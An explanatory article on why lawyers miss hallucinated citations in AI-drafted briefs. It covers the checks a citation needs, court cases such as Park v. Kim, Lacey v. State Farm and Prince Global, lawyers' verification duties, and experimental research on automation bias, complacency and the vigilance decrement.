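# Automation bias and verification fatigue among lawyers reviewing AI drafts

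## What must a lawyer check in an AI draft, and what are automation bias and verification fatigue?

Lawyers use generative AI to write all or part of their briefs, memos and contracts. These drafts usually cite authorities, meaning the cases, statutes and other legal sources that support a statement of law, and some of those authorities may be false. A hallucinated citation is an AI-generated citation to an authority that does not exist or does not match its reference. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, so the draft needs to be checked first. Yet false authorities have passed such checks even at firms with written policies and a second reviewer. Two ideas help explain why. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgment. Verification fatigue is a working label for the decline in the care or completeness of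 checking over many checks, and psychologists have no established measure of it.

### Six checks for one citation

In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, a plaintiff told a Colorado federal court that judges hold "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct," and cited *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc.*, 501 U.S. 32 (1991). *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a study of how well AI systems detect false citations, uses this sentence as an example of an error, though it reads well and makes a conventional point. Finding the error takes a series of separate checks.

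A lawyer first checks whether the cited authority exists. The reference is to volume 501 of the United States Reports, page 32, and a decision does begin there. In the test set that Liu and colleagues built, 132 correct citations returned no result on CourtListener, a free nonprofit repository of US opinions, so a lawyer who finds nothing there has to look elsewhere before calling the case a fake.

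The lawyer must also check that the case name matches the citation, as it does for *Chambers*. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, an attorney cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." as 2019 WL 1396975, but on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's subscription research service, that number leads to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Someone who typed in the number and saw a real opinion could easily have missed the mismatch.

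A lawyer must next check the pincite, the exact page or paragraph that a citation points to. The *Harris* citation, as Liu and colleagues reproduce it, has no pincite, so the reader has to search the whole opinion. An Ohio federal court warned one attorney that it would disregard case citations without pincites. Pincites are harder to check without a subscription, because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. In the study, 19.9% of the opinions that the AI checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

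*Harris* fails on the quotation, because the quoted words do not appear in *Chambers*. A lawyer can find this error only by comparing the quotation with the opinion word for word.

A lawyer must separately check whether the holding supports the proposition. *Chambers* does concern the power of federal courts to sanction bad-faith conduct, so the *Harris* sentence might well have been acceptable as a paraphrase. The problem was worse in a defense attorney's brief in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, which described a Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, as emphasizing that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of defamatory statements. The case is real, but Liu and colleagues found nothing in the opinion on that subject.

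Finally, the authority must still be good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has displaced it. Commercial citators, which track how later courts have treated a case, provide this information, but CourtListener does not. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, an appellate specialist's account of his own practice, Ehrlich (2026) recommends pulling every case in Westlaw, where the citator KeyCite runs automatically. His experience also argues against asking the drafting model instead. Across several sessions, and despite his corrections, a model's output repeatedly included the false claim that a key case was no longer binding because the Supreme Court had granted review, when the court had denied review.

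### Which errors show on the page

Liu and colleagues derived a taxonomy of five errors from filings like these. They planted the pincite and misquote examples below in real briefs for their tests; the other three examples come from court filings.

| Error | What is wrong | Example | How a checker finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The reference leads to no real case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Search the case-law databases |
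| Case name mismatch | Name and reference belong to two different cases | *Tinch* under the number of *Dolberry* | Look up the reference and compare the name |
| Incorrect pincite | Right case, wrong page | 830 F.3d at 511 instead of 514 | Turn to the page |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words are not in the case | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | Compare word for word |
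| Content misrepresentation | A real case does not support the proposition | *Blackwell v. Eskin* on defamation | Read the opinion |

One citation can combine several of these errors. The table has no row for whether a case is still good law. That needs a separate check because a lawyer can get an overruled case's name, page, quotation and holding right and still mislead the court.

A lawyer can spot few of these errors by reading the draft alone. A missing pincite is visible, and so is a case name and year with no reporter reference, as in "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". One of the planted citations reads "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", and a California lawyer might remember that the California Reporter had only reached its third series when the underlying briefs were filed. The fake citation at issue in the Second Circuit's *Park v. Kim* (2024) was harder to spot. It gave the case name "Matter of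 Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Servs., Inc.," and the reference 114 A.D.3d 947, supposedly from a New York appellate court in 2014. The reporter and the court are real and the form is right, so a lawyer could not tell from the citation alone that the case does not exist.

Ehrlich distinguishes recognition-based proofreading, in which a lawyer reads the document and stops at whatever looks wrong, from verification-based proofreading, in which she opens the source and asks whether she can independently confirm what the document attributes to it. Recognition was often enough when the lawyer, or someone she trusted, had found the case and copied out the quotation, because copying it also checked its wording. Nobody has done that copying for an AI draft, so the lawyer has to compare every quotation with its source word for word.

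He adds that over successive drafts a model can alter facts unrelated to case law, such as a date, a dollar amount, or which party is the plaintiff. A taxonomy of citations doesn't cover these errors, and no legal database helps find them, so the lawyer has to compare the new draft with the old one and with the record.

### What the draft leaves out

A patient reviewer can test the words in a draft one by one, but it is harder to check for an authority that the draft should have cited and did not.

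Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing," according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues given in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring. It leads to omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it, and commission errors, in which they act on the machine's wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns clinicians about risky prescriptions, found both. Participants missed prescribing errors that triggered no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically incorrect.

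These terms need some adjustment for law because a drafting system is not an alarm. Here, a lawyer makes a commission error by accepting something false that the machine supplied, and an omission error by failing to notice something it left out or did not flag. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI, applies the same terms to faults in the draft itself. Fabricated citations, misquotes and misstated holdings are errors of commission, while a missing material fact or controlling authority (a decision the court is bound to follow) is an error of omission.

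Williams argues that reviewing a draft means comparing what it contains with the sources, which cannot reveal an authority the draft leaves out. The lawyer can find that authority only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do, so he concludes that reviewing the output cannot discharge the duty "even in principle." He cites a New York judge who identified a major problem, "jurisdictional slippage," in which AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

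He contrasts this with technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed set of documents for disclosure to the other side. Because the set is fixed, lawyers can estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found. A brief has no fixed set of sources from which to calculate that share. If researchers measured the failure rates that Williams wants, a lawyer could learn how often a tool omits controlling authority on a certain kind of task, but not whether the draft in front of her omits any.

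Experienced lawyers do notice gaps. A specialist who reads a brief on her own subject may see at once that the leading case is missing, and a citator may list a later, contrary decision while she is checking something else. Most of the argument still holds, because she finds the first gap from memory and the second through a fresh search. These examples matter more as a warning about who does the review, since a junior associate new to the field has no such memory to draw on.

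Ehrlich describes how the gap arises. A lawyer asks an AI system for a case that stands for a proposition, receives one, confirms that it does, and stops. The case passes every check in the table, but the lawyer misses the contrary line of authority because they didn't look for it.

### The duty to verify

American lawyers had to check their authorities long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an attorney who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions are supported by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. The Second Circuit applied this rule to the use of ChatGPT in *Park v. Kim*. Attorney Jae Lee's reply brief cited only two court decisions, and the judges could not find one of them. Lee explained that she had asked ChatGPT for a supporting case after failing to find one herself.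 The court held that attorneys must, at a minimum, read the authorities they cite to confirm that those authorities exist and are valid, and it referred Lee to its Grievance Panel. A judge's rule on the Southern District of New York's website builds on that decision and requires filers to certify that they have verified all cited sources for accuracy.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, is more flexible. Under the opinion, as Williams quotes it, the right amount of independent verification depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may do less if prior testing of the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results." This is in slight tension with *Park v. Kim*. The most natural way to reconcile them is to treat reading each cited authority as the minimum and let the tool and task determine only how much further checking is needed.

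New York's state courts have their own AI rule, 22 NYCRR Part 161, in force since June 1, 2026. The New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), the order that created it, allows lawyers and parties to use AI without disclosing it. An appendix to the order contains a model rule that each court may adopt. Under the model rule, a filer must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated or fictitious material, and the signature certifies that this review took place. The New York Unified Court System's *New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice to the bar, presents this duty as part of the rule now in force, although the order leaves its adoption to each court. Where a court has not adopted it, the older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments still apply. Those rules also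 have to cover some errors that the model rule may not, since an overruled case or a wrong pincite is not obviously "fabricated or fictitious."

Williams maps these duties onto concepts from research on people and machines:

- Understanding a tool's capabilities and limits is calibration. A lawyer is well calibrated when her confidence in the tool matches what it can do.
- Verifying in proportion to tool and task is functional specificity, which means that her confidence attaches to particular functions and not to the system as a whole.
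- Reviewing before filing is the reliance decision, to keep the output or override it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two rates measure it for a given tool and task: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

Lee's explanation in *Park v. Kim* illustrates a lack of functional specificity. She wrote that ChatGPT had given her reliable information before, such as when she used it to find sources for an antique furniture key.

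The mapping is persuasive, except that appropriate reliance means accepting good output as well as rejecting bad output, and the legal duties enforce only the second. A court can sanction a lawyer for accepting a false case but hardly for throwing out a good one, so a lawyer who wants only to avoid sanctions has reason to distrust everything and spend hours checking it. Williams's larger complaint is that lawyers lack the evidence to decide how much to check. A lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. He argues that existing studies measure only the first, for particular tools at single moments. Without the rest, she can decline the work, do without the tool, confine it to subtasks that she can verify, check everything, or check part and accept the risk. Her signature certifies that a review occurred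 but doesn't show whether it was any good.

### How a check can fail

A lawyer who files an AI draft without opening any of the sources it cites has not checked it. In *Park v. Kim*, the judges concluded that Lee appeared to have made no inquiry at all. A lawyer may skip the check because she trusts the machine, but also because she doesn't know what the tool does, faces a deadline, or doesn't care. The remaining terms instead describe checks that miss an error.

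Automation bias can affect a lawyer even when she has the source open on her screen. She sees that the case is real and on the right subject, then relies on the draft's account of the holding instead of reading the case to check it.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that is usually right, mainly when other tasks compete for attention. For example, a lawyer who has found the first thirty citations sound might open only every third source while on the phone with a client. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency among experts as well as novices. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on medical AI, identifies the end of a shift as another time when people catch the fewest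 errors.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals as time on a monitoring task grows. A lawyer affected by it still opens every source and means to compare every quotation, but after two hours she misses a changed word. With verification fatigue, she may start skipping steps, so that she begins with all six checks but by the fiftieth citation confirms only that the case exists. The two overlap because verification fatigue, as defined here, includes a loss of care as well as of completeness.

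Real episodes are harder to classify than hypothetical ones. Ehrlich was working through a brief that cited one case three times. The first citation was accurate, as was the discussion accompanying the second. The third came with a pithy quotation that summarized the holding correctly, but the model had made it up. He missed it at first and caught it only because he decided to check the quotation just before handing the brief to his paralegal. He says he had treated the case as already verified because the first two citations were accurate. This resembles complacency, but he mentions no competing task, and one lawyer's recollection is not enough to establish which process was at work.

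The amount of checking can be very large. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected, which predates the common use of generative AI, ran to 193 pages and had over 1,000 citations. In their tests, newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document than older ones did, and chose more obscure cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had over 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. A lawyer is less likely to know obscure cases from memory, so she has to open more sources and is less likely to spot a wrong one unaided.

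## What went wrong in the review when false authorities reached a court?

Judges who find a false authority usually ask whether the lawyer checked it, but rarely how. Most sanctions orders therefore contain little about which sources the reviewer opened, how long she spent on them, or whether she knew a machine had written the text. In a few cases, though, lawyers and judges have explained the review in sworn declarations, testimony or letters.

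The lawyers' accounts fall into three groups: no check, a partial check, and a check that failed. Only the last two can involve a lapse in attention, so a design that keeps reviewers alert does not help when nobody reviews the draft.

### No check

The longest account of an unchecked brief comes from Judge Katherine Polk Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in the Southern District of New York. In February 2026 she entered default judgment against Affable Avenue because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept filing false citations. He filed the first batch in June 2025, in a brief supporting a motion to dismiss. Two days later Joel MacMull, a co-defendant's lawyer, emailed Feldman a list of at least thirteen cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words he had quoted. Feldman replied by asking MacMull to "run" a replacement brief,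 which MacMull and Failla both took as a request to check the citations for him.

At a hearing that August, Feldman described his methods under oath. He had looked for cases on Google and on vLex, a research service with some AI features. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and ran it through AI once more. He had sometimes used the Westlaw and Lexis accounts at a bar association library for this kind of work, but said he had no time to go there before this filing. Failla asked whether he had fully cite-checked the brief himself, and he said he had not. She remarked that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, and he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

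The only evidence for the three rounds of AI review is Feldman's own account. He claimed that the automated checks had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla rejected this explanation as incoherent. She concluded that he had used AI to generate the nonexistent cases and false quotations and had never properly verified them. If the three rounds took place and she is right about where the errors came from, the software missed 14 fake cases.

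It is harder to tell what went wrong in Feldman's later filings. In his proposed reply brief, he cited a nonexistent *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, although he had correctly cited the *Himmelstein* decision he meant in an earlier letter. He testified that for this brief he had listed every case in a spreadsheet, downloaded each one from PACER, the federal courts' online document system, and gone through the citations one by one without reviewing the substance. If true, this would be a remarkable failure, because he already knew that Failla was examining his citations closely. She did not believe him, and instead accepted the simpler explanation that AI had produced the citation and he had not verified it.

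The two federal judges who withdrew error-ridden orders in 2025 also described drafts that had skipped review. Judge Henry Wingate, of Mississippi, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesize public information from the docket for an order issued on July 20. The court had posted an early draft that had not gone through his chambers' usual levels of review, which include cite-checking tools, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Judge Julien Neals, of New Jersey, told the committee that his draft in a securities lawsuit "was released in error — human error" (Reuters, 2025). He wrote, in a letter quoted by FedScoop, that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the draft without telling anyone and "contrary to not only chambers policy but also the relevant law school policy."

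Both judges were explaining their own mistakes, and releasing the wrong draft is less embarrassing than reading it and missing the errors. If their accounts are right, the drafts were never reviewed, so no reviewer overlooked the errors. Wingate has since added a second independent review and requires his staff to print every cited case and attach it to the final draft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. These steps would help only if the draft went through review, which his chambers' procedure failed to ensure.

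The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal that the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, may not have used AI. She cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in her brief's "standard of review" section, which sets out how closely the appeals court should examine the decision below. According to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), she denied at oral argument that she had used AI. She later wrote to the court that she had copied the cases from another brief, which she could no longer locate, and apologized for not verifying them. Bott (2026) reported in *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* that the judges considered her denial "plausible." They admonished her without considering further sanctions. She was a former chief federal immigration judge, so inexperience is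 an unlikely explanation.

Lawyers reused passages from old briefs long before AI, and a standard of review is natural to copy because it changes little from case to case. The practice was reasonably safe if someone had once checked the passage. Now a lawyer who doesn't use AI herself may copy a hallucinated citation from a colleague's brief, and a rule about her own use of AI would not require her to check it.

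### A partial check

The record is much fuller in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). The court had appointed a retired magistrate judge named Wilner as special master to deal with the parties' disputes over documents. He required sworn declarations from the plaintiff's lawyers and attached them to his order. The declarations show who handled the brief on each day.

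Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. In April 2025 Wilner asked for a short brief on whether State Farm could withhold certain documents as privileged. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial scheduled to start the day the brief was due. He researched an outline with two legal AI tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw's, and with Google's general-purpose Gemini. On April 9 he emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. Keian Vahedy, a K&L Gates associate, drafted the brief from it. Ryan Keech, a partner at the same firm, read the draft on a Saturday morning and gave high-level comments but did not go through the citations. Ellis George then finalized and filed the brief. Keech had assumed that Ellis George would check the citations thoroughly before filing, while Copeland assumed that someone already had.

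Vahedy verified that each case he found in his own Westlaw research was valid and supported the point, but he did not check the cases in Copeland's outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and knew its standards, and he believed that its lawyers had already cite-checked the outline. The finished brief therefore mixed cases he had verified with cases nobody had, and only he could have told them apart. Wilner found that about nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way.

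This is not a clear example of automation bias, because Vahedy and Keech didn't know that AI was involved and so could not have been deferring to it. They trusted a senior colleague they had worked with for years. The AI tools' output reached K&L Gates as a partner's outline, and Vahedy trusted it as he would trust a partner. Copeland's reliance on the tools comes closer to automation bias, since he believed that his notes from them accurately reflected current law, although he allowed that he might have made errors in copying them down.

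K&L Gates had an AI policy that blocked access to tools such as CoCounsel for lawyers who had not completed the firm's training, and neither Vahedy nor Keech had access. The policy only controlled which tools the firm's lawyers could use, so it did nothing about AI text that another firm sent by email.

Wilner received the brief at about noon on April 14 and looked up several of its cases on Westlaw. He could not find the words the lawyers had quoted from *National Steel Products*, and he could not find *Booth v. Allstate* by citation or name. At about four o'clock he emailed the lawyers and asked them to check those two. Around the same time, the lawyers filed a second version to fix the placement of some screenshots, with stray typing in the middle of the false *National Steel* quotation. By about six they had filed a third version that addressed both of his queries. Vahedy wrote to him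 that the two references had been "inadvertently included."

None of the lawyers described rechecking the other 25 citations that afternoon. Keech later said he knew by then that the cite check "had issues," but was confident that they were mostly limited to the two citations Wilner had named and probably came from formatting trouble. He and his colleagues treated the query as a list of errors to fix rather than as evidence about the whole brief, even though Wilner had looked up only several of the cases and two had failed.

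He then ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, and within three days they had checked every citation. They corrected ten authorities in their declarations. They could not find two of the cases, six had faulty quotations, and two had only a wrong pincite. Wilner had named two of the ten in his email. The other eight were still in the third version, including *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, the second case that appears not to exist. Excluding the two wrong pincites, a kind of mistake Wilner considered mild, leaves six, which fits his count of a half-dozen AI errors in that version.

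In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a lawyer named Kachouroff said he had delegated citation checking to his co-counsel, although both had signed the filing. A reader might have assumed from the two signatures that both lawyers had checked the citations.

### A check that failed

Sullivan & Cromwell's filing in *In re Prince Global Holdings* is the best-known case in which lawyers may have missed errors despite a full check. On April 9, 2026, the firm asked a New York bankruptcy court for emergency relief on behalf of liquidators appointed in the British Virgin Islands. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, one of its lawyers, wrote to the judge that the motion contained inaccurate citations and other errors, some of them AI hallucinations. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had pointed out the errors.

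Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote in its letter that lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and that the firm tracks whether they have. They are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything." Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy. The firm also has a separate policy on reviewing legal citations, whatever their source, but he wrote that "this review process did not identify the inaccurate citations generated by AI." The review also missed errors that appeared to come wholly or partly from manual work.

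Somebody seems to have reviewed the citations and missed the errors. The firm did not say who the reviewers were, which sources they opened, how much time they had, or whether they knew that a colleague had used AI. Its description would fit a reviewer who opened every case but overlooked a changed word, or one who only skimmed the citations for correct form. *Prince Global* therefore counts only provisionally as a failed check.

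The schedule of errors attached to the letter has 21 entries for the motion and another 21 for other documents in the case. One entry can contain several errors, so a count of errors will be higher than a count of entries. The entries vary in seriousness. The correction to paragraph 42 changes the numbering and a few words inside a quotation, while the one to paragraph 59 removes a statement that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code permits relief "on an ex parte basis," meaning without notice to the other side. The firm was asking for that kind of relief, and a reviewer could have checked the quoted words against the statute in a minute or two.

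Many of the corrections are to page numbers. Two decisions, *BYJU's Alpha* and *Iovate*, needed new pincites in a total of seven paragraphs. A reviewer who turned to the cited page in either case should have noticed that something was wrong, and would then have had reason to check the other citations to that case. Judging from the pattern of errors, the reviewers probably confirmed at most that these cases existed, and the pattern would be the same if they had opened nothing.

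The firm did not identify which errors in the motion came from AI, but it attributed those in the other documents to clerical slips and did not believe AI had caused them. Two of those errors were incorrect subtitles for reports on scam compounds, one by the United Nations human rights office and the other by Amnesty International. The incorrect subtitles described the subject well enough, and either a language model or a person citing from memory could easily make that kind of error. An outsider cannot tell from the schedule which it was, and the firm, which investigated within days, may not have been certain either.

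In a smaller example from *Lacey*, the reviewers did open the sources. When Wilner queried the *National Steel* quotation, Vahedy confirmed the replacement text before the lawyers filed the third version of the brief. The new words were in the opinion, but Wilner found them on page 483, and the brief still cited page 489. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy then all said in sworn declarations that the correct page was 477. Unless the same language appears on both pages, three lawyers under threat of sanctions got the page wrong in the declarations meant to correct it. Copeland and Keech also offered the same 1988 New York decision to support the point for which the brief had cited *Booth*. Both cited it to "A.2d," the Atlantic Reporter, which does not carry New York cases, instead of "A.D.2d," the Appellate Division's own reports.

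These small mistakes would not have misled anyone about the law, but they are useful because they come from a check that certainly took place, by people with every reason to be careful. Copeland had compared his findings with his colleagues', so the matching lists are not three independent checks. This case cannot settle why a second reviewer so often repeats the previous reviewer's error.

### Who found the errors

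| Case | Where the false text came from | Check before filing or release | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flycatcher* | AI, as the judge found | None by a person | A co-defendant's lawyer, two days after filing |
| Mississippi and New Jersey orders | AI tools that a clerk and an intern used | None, by the judges' accounts | Litigants |
| *Dec* | Another brief, by counsel's account | None | Apparently the judges |
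| *Lacey* | A co-counsel's AI-assisted outline | The associate's own cases only | The special master, the same day |
| *Prince Global* | AI and manual errors | A citation review of unknown extent | Another law firm, in about a week |

In all of these cases, someone other than the people responsible for the document found the errors first. This is partly because a lawyer who catches a fake case before filing deletes it, and no court hears of it. Successful reviews therefore leave almost no public trace, and nobody can work out from these cases how often review succeeds.

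The people who found the errors often had a reason to read the cited cases. MacMull's client had filed its own motion to dismiss in the same lawsuit. Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he looked up the decisions to learn more. He might not have checked a less interesting brief. He also wrote that he had come close to including the false authorities in a judicial order.

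The false citations in *Dec*, by contrast, concerned the standard of review. Lawyers on both sides often agree on that standard, so neither has much reason to look up the cases that support it. The government's lawyers did not notice that two of the citations were fake, and the court mentioned this when it criticized the lawyer who had filed them. *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (Berman, 2026) suggests that lawyers may be moving toward a duty to catch their opponents' hallucinated authorities. However, the court's criticism of the government's lawyers was mild and fell far short of establishing an enforceable duty. Nobody knows whether those lawyers looked up the citations and missed the problem or never looked, so their failure cannot be classified with the others.

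Courts probably hear more about false authorities that could affect the outcome, because opponents look hardest at authorities that hurt their clients, and judges at those that might decide the motion. A false citation for a point that everyone accepts can stay on the docket unnoticed for years. Nonexistent cases are also likely to be overrepresented, relative to misstated holdings, among the errors that courts describe, because they are easier to detect. Wilner needed only a quick search to expose *Booth*, but finding a misstated holding would have taken a careful reading.

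### How many cases there are

To gauge how common such cases are, lawyers and journalists usually turn to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. He collects decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. By the end of 2025 he had several hundred, enough to show that the cases above are not isolated. He has kept adding more, so any exact total is soon out of date.

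Charlotin's list is not enough to show how often review fails, because it includes only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. *Lacey* nearly failed to meet the second condition. If Wilner had accepted Vahedy's email, he would have had no reason to write a sanctions order, and a brief with six more AI errors would have stayed in the file.

The database also includes people who represent themselves. They have no firm policy and no colleague to do a second check, and many have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis. Their filings provide a good deal of evidence about access to legal help but very little about how lawyers review AI drafts, so the full total overstates the number of lawyers' mistakes. The lawyers' share also mixes different kinds of cases. An entry usually records what was false and how the court responded, but not what the lawyer did to check it. Feldman's brief and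 Sullivan & Cromwell's motion would each count as one case.

The biggest gap in the data is the number of AI-written filings without false authorities. If lawyers were responsible for 500 of the listed cases and had filed 50,000 AI-written briefs in the same period, one brief in every 100 would have led to a recorded case. With five million briefs, it would have been one in every 10,000. Nobody has a reliable count of these briefs, and some courts, such as New York's state courts, let lawyers use AI without disclosing it.

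For the same reason, growth in the database is hard to interpret. The total could rise because lawyers are checking less carefully, because they are using AI more often while checking just as well as before, or because judges and opponents are getting better at spotting fakes. The database also can't show which kind of review works best. A firm whose lawyers open every source before filing should rarely or never appear in it, but the same is true of a firm that hardly uses AI or whose opponents don't look up its cases.

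## Why do people miss errors when a machine is usually right?

Experimental psychologists can measure how often people miss errors, which court records don't show, because they plant the errors and count how many go unnoticed. Since the 1940s they have done this with clock faces, simulated cockpits and images of luggage. Many participants were students, though some were pilots, radiologists or security officers, and the errors were usually signals on a screen. Anyone who applies the results to lawyers reading briefs therefore has to justify each step of the comparison.

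### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a computer flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, throughout the four 30-minute sessions. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

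This comparison supports the claim that people with other work to do watch a machine less closely when its performance never changes. It does not show that they watch a good machine less closely than a bad one, because the steady group included people whose routine was poor. An AI system's performance may well change within a single draft, since it can be reliable on landmark cases and unreliable on obscure ones. But a reviewer learns about the change only by catching errors, so the system looks steady to her if she misses the first two.

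The result for people who only monitored is more encouraging. A lawyer who sets aside an hour just to compare citations with their sources is in a similar position. A partner who reads the draft for its argument, its tone and its chances with a particular judge, and hopes to notice bad citations along the way, is closer to the participants who were also steering. But reading for several purposes may not divide attention as badly as flying a simulated aircraft.

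*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues compared one automated routine with another. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when any gauge on the screen entered a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

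Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so having the aid made them worse at noticing. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. In Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, the average number of wrong instructions followed was 3.25.

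Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 1999 article that people without the aid did better, which matches the results for the unannounced events but not the total score.

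A law firm could face the same trade-off after adopting an AI tool. Its briefs might improve on average, with fewer missed arguments and clumsy paragraphs, while more of them contain a fake case. The simulation counted every event equally, but one fake case may matter more to a judge than the brief's 39 correct citations.

The students relied on the aid, but their answers to a questionnaire suggest that they did not trust it too much. The aid announced 94% of events, and the students' average estimate was about 81%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for following wrong instructions, although people who had relied on the aid would probably have said so afterwards in any case. It is unclear whether students who thought the aid more reliable made more errors or fewer, because Skitka's table and her discussion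 of it seem to contradict each other.

The simulation also doesn't show why the students followed wrong instructions. Skitka considers two explanations, that they didn't look at the gauges or that they looked but gave more weight to the aid. A law firm that makes its lawyers open every opinion deals only with the first problem.

### Attention and experience

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that a person with several things to do gives less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. She may then miss a problem because she didn't look at the instruments, or because she looked without taking in what they showed. Each time her inattention has no bad consequences, she has a little more reason to keep her attention elsewhere. If she notices a failure, she has more reason to watch the machine.

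This helps explain why experts miss errors too and why, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, simple practice does not remove complacency. When people practice with a machine that is usually right, they check its work and mostly find nothing wrong. A senior litigator may recognize more wrong citations on sight than a junior associate, but she has no more attention to spare, and probably less.

Lawyers also get poor feedback on their checking. If a lawyer files a false citation and neither the judge nor the other side looks it up, she sees no sign that anything was wrong. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the government's lawyers did not notice two fake cases cited by the opposing lawyer. If the judges had missed them too, she would have had no reason to change how she worked.

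In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the whole idea of complacency. A person who has to watch several things will sometimes be looking at the wrong one, even if she divides her time perfectly, so a missed signal doesn't show that she watched too little. Experimenters would need to work out the best division of attention and then show that people fell short of it. This is a good objection to much of the research, but it is weaker against Skitka's experiment, because the students with the aid steered no better than those without it. If the students with the aid had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved.

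### Long sessions

Research on tired or bored people monitoring equipment began with radar during the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why operators missed signals late in a watch. His paper *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) describes a two-hour test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter in each half hour after that, so most of the decline came early.

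Later researchers found the same vigilance decrement in people watching for computer intrusions, operating semi-automated trains and supervising industrial processes, but it does not appear in every long task. In *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention*, Parasuraman (1979) found that people became worse at telling signals from other events when the events came quickly and people also had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

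A lawyer sets her own pace, so she checks citations quickly only if she chooses to. If she reads a quotation in the draft, then switches windows and scrolls through the opinion to find it, she is comparing from memory and may miss a synonym substituted for the original word. Placing the two texts side by side lets her compare them directly. The arrangement of her screen could therefore matter as much as how long she has worked, though this is an inference from experiments with much simpler material.

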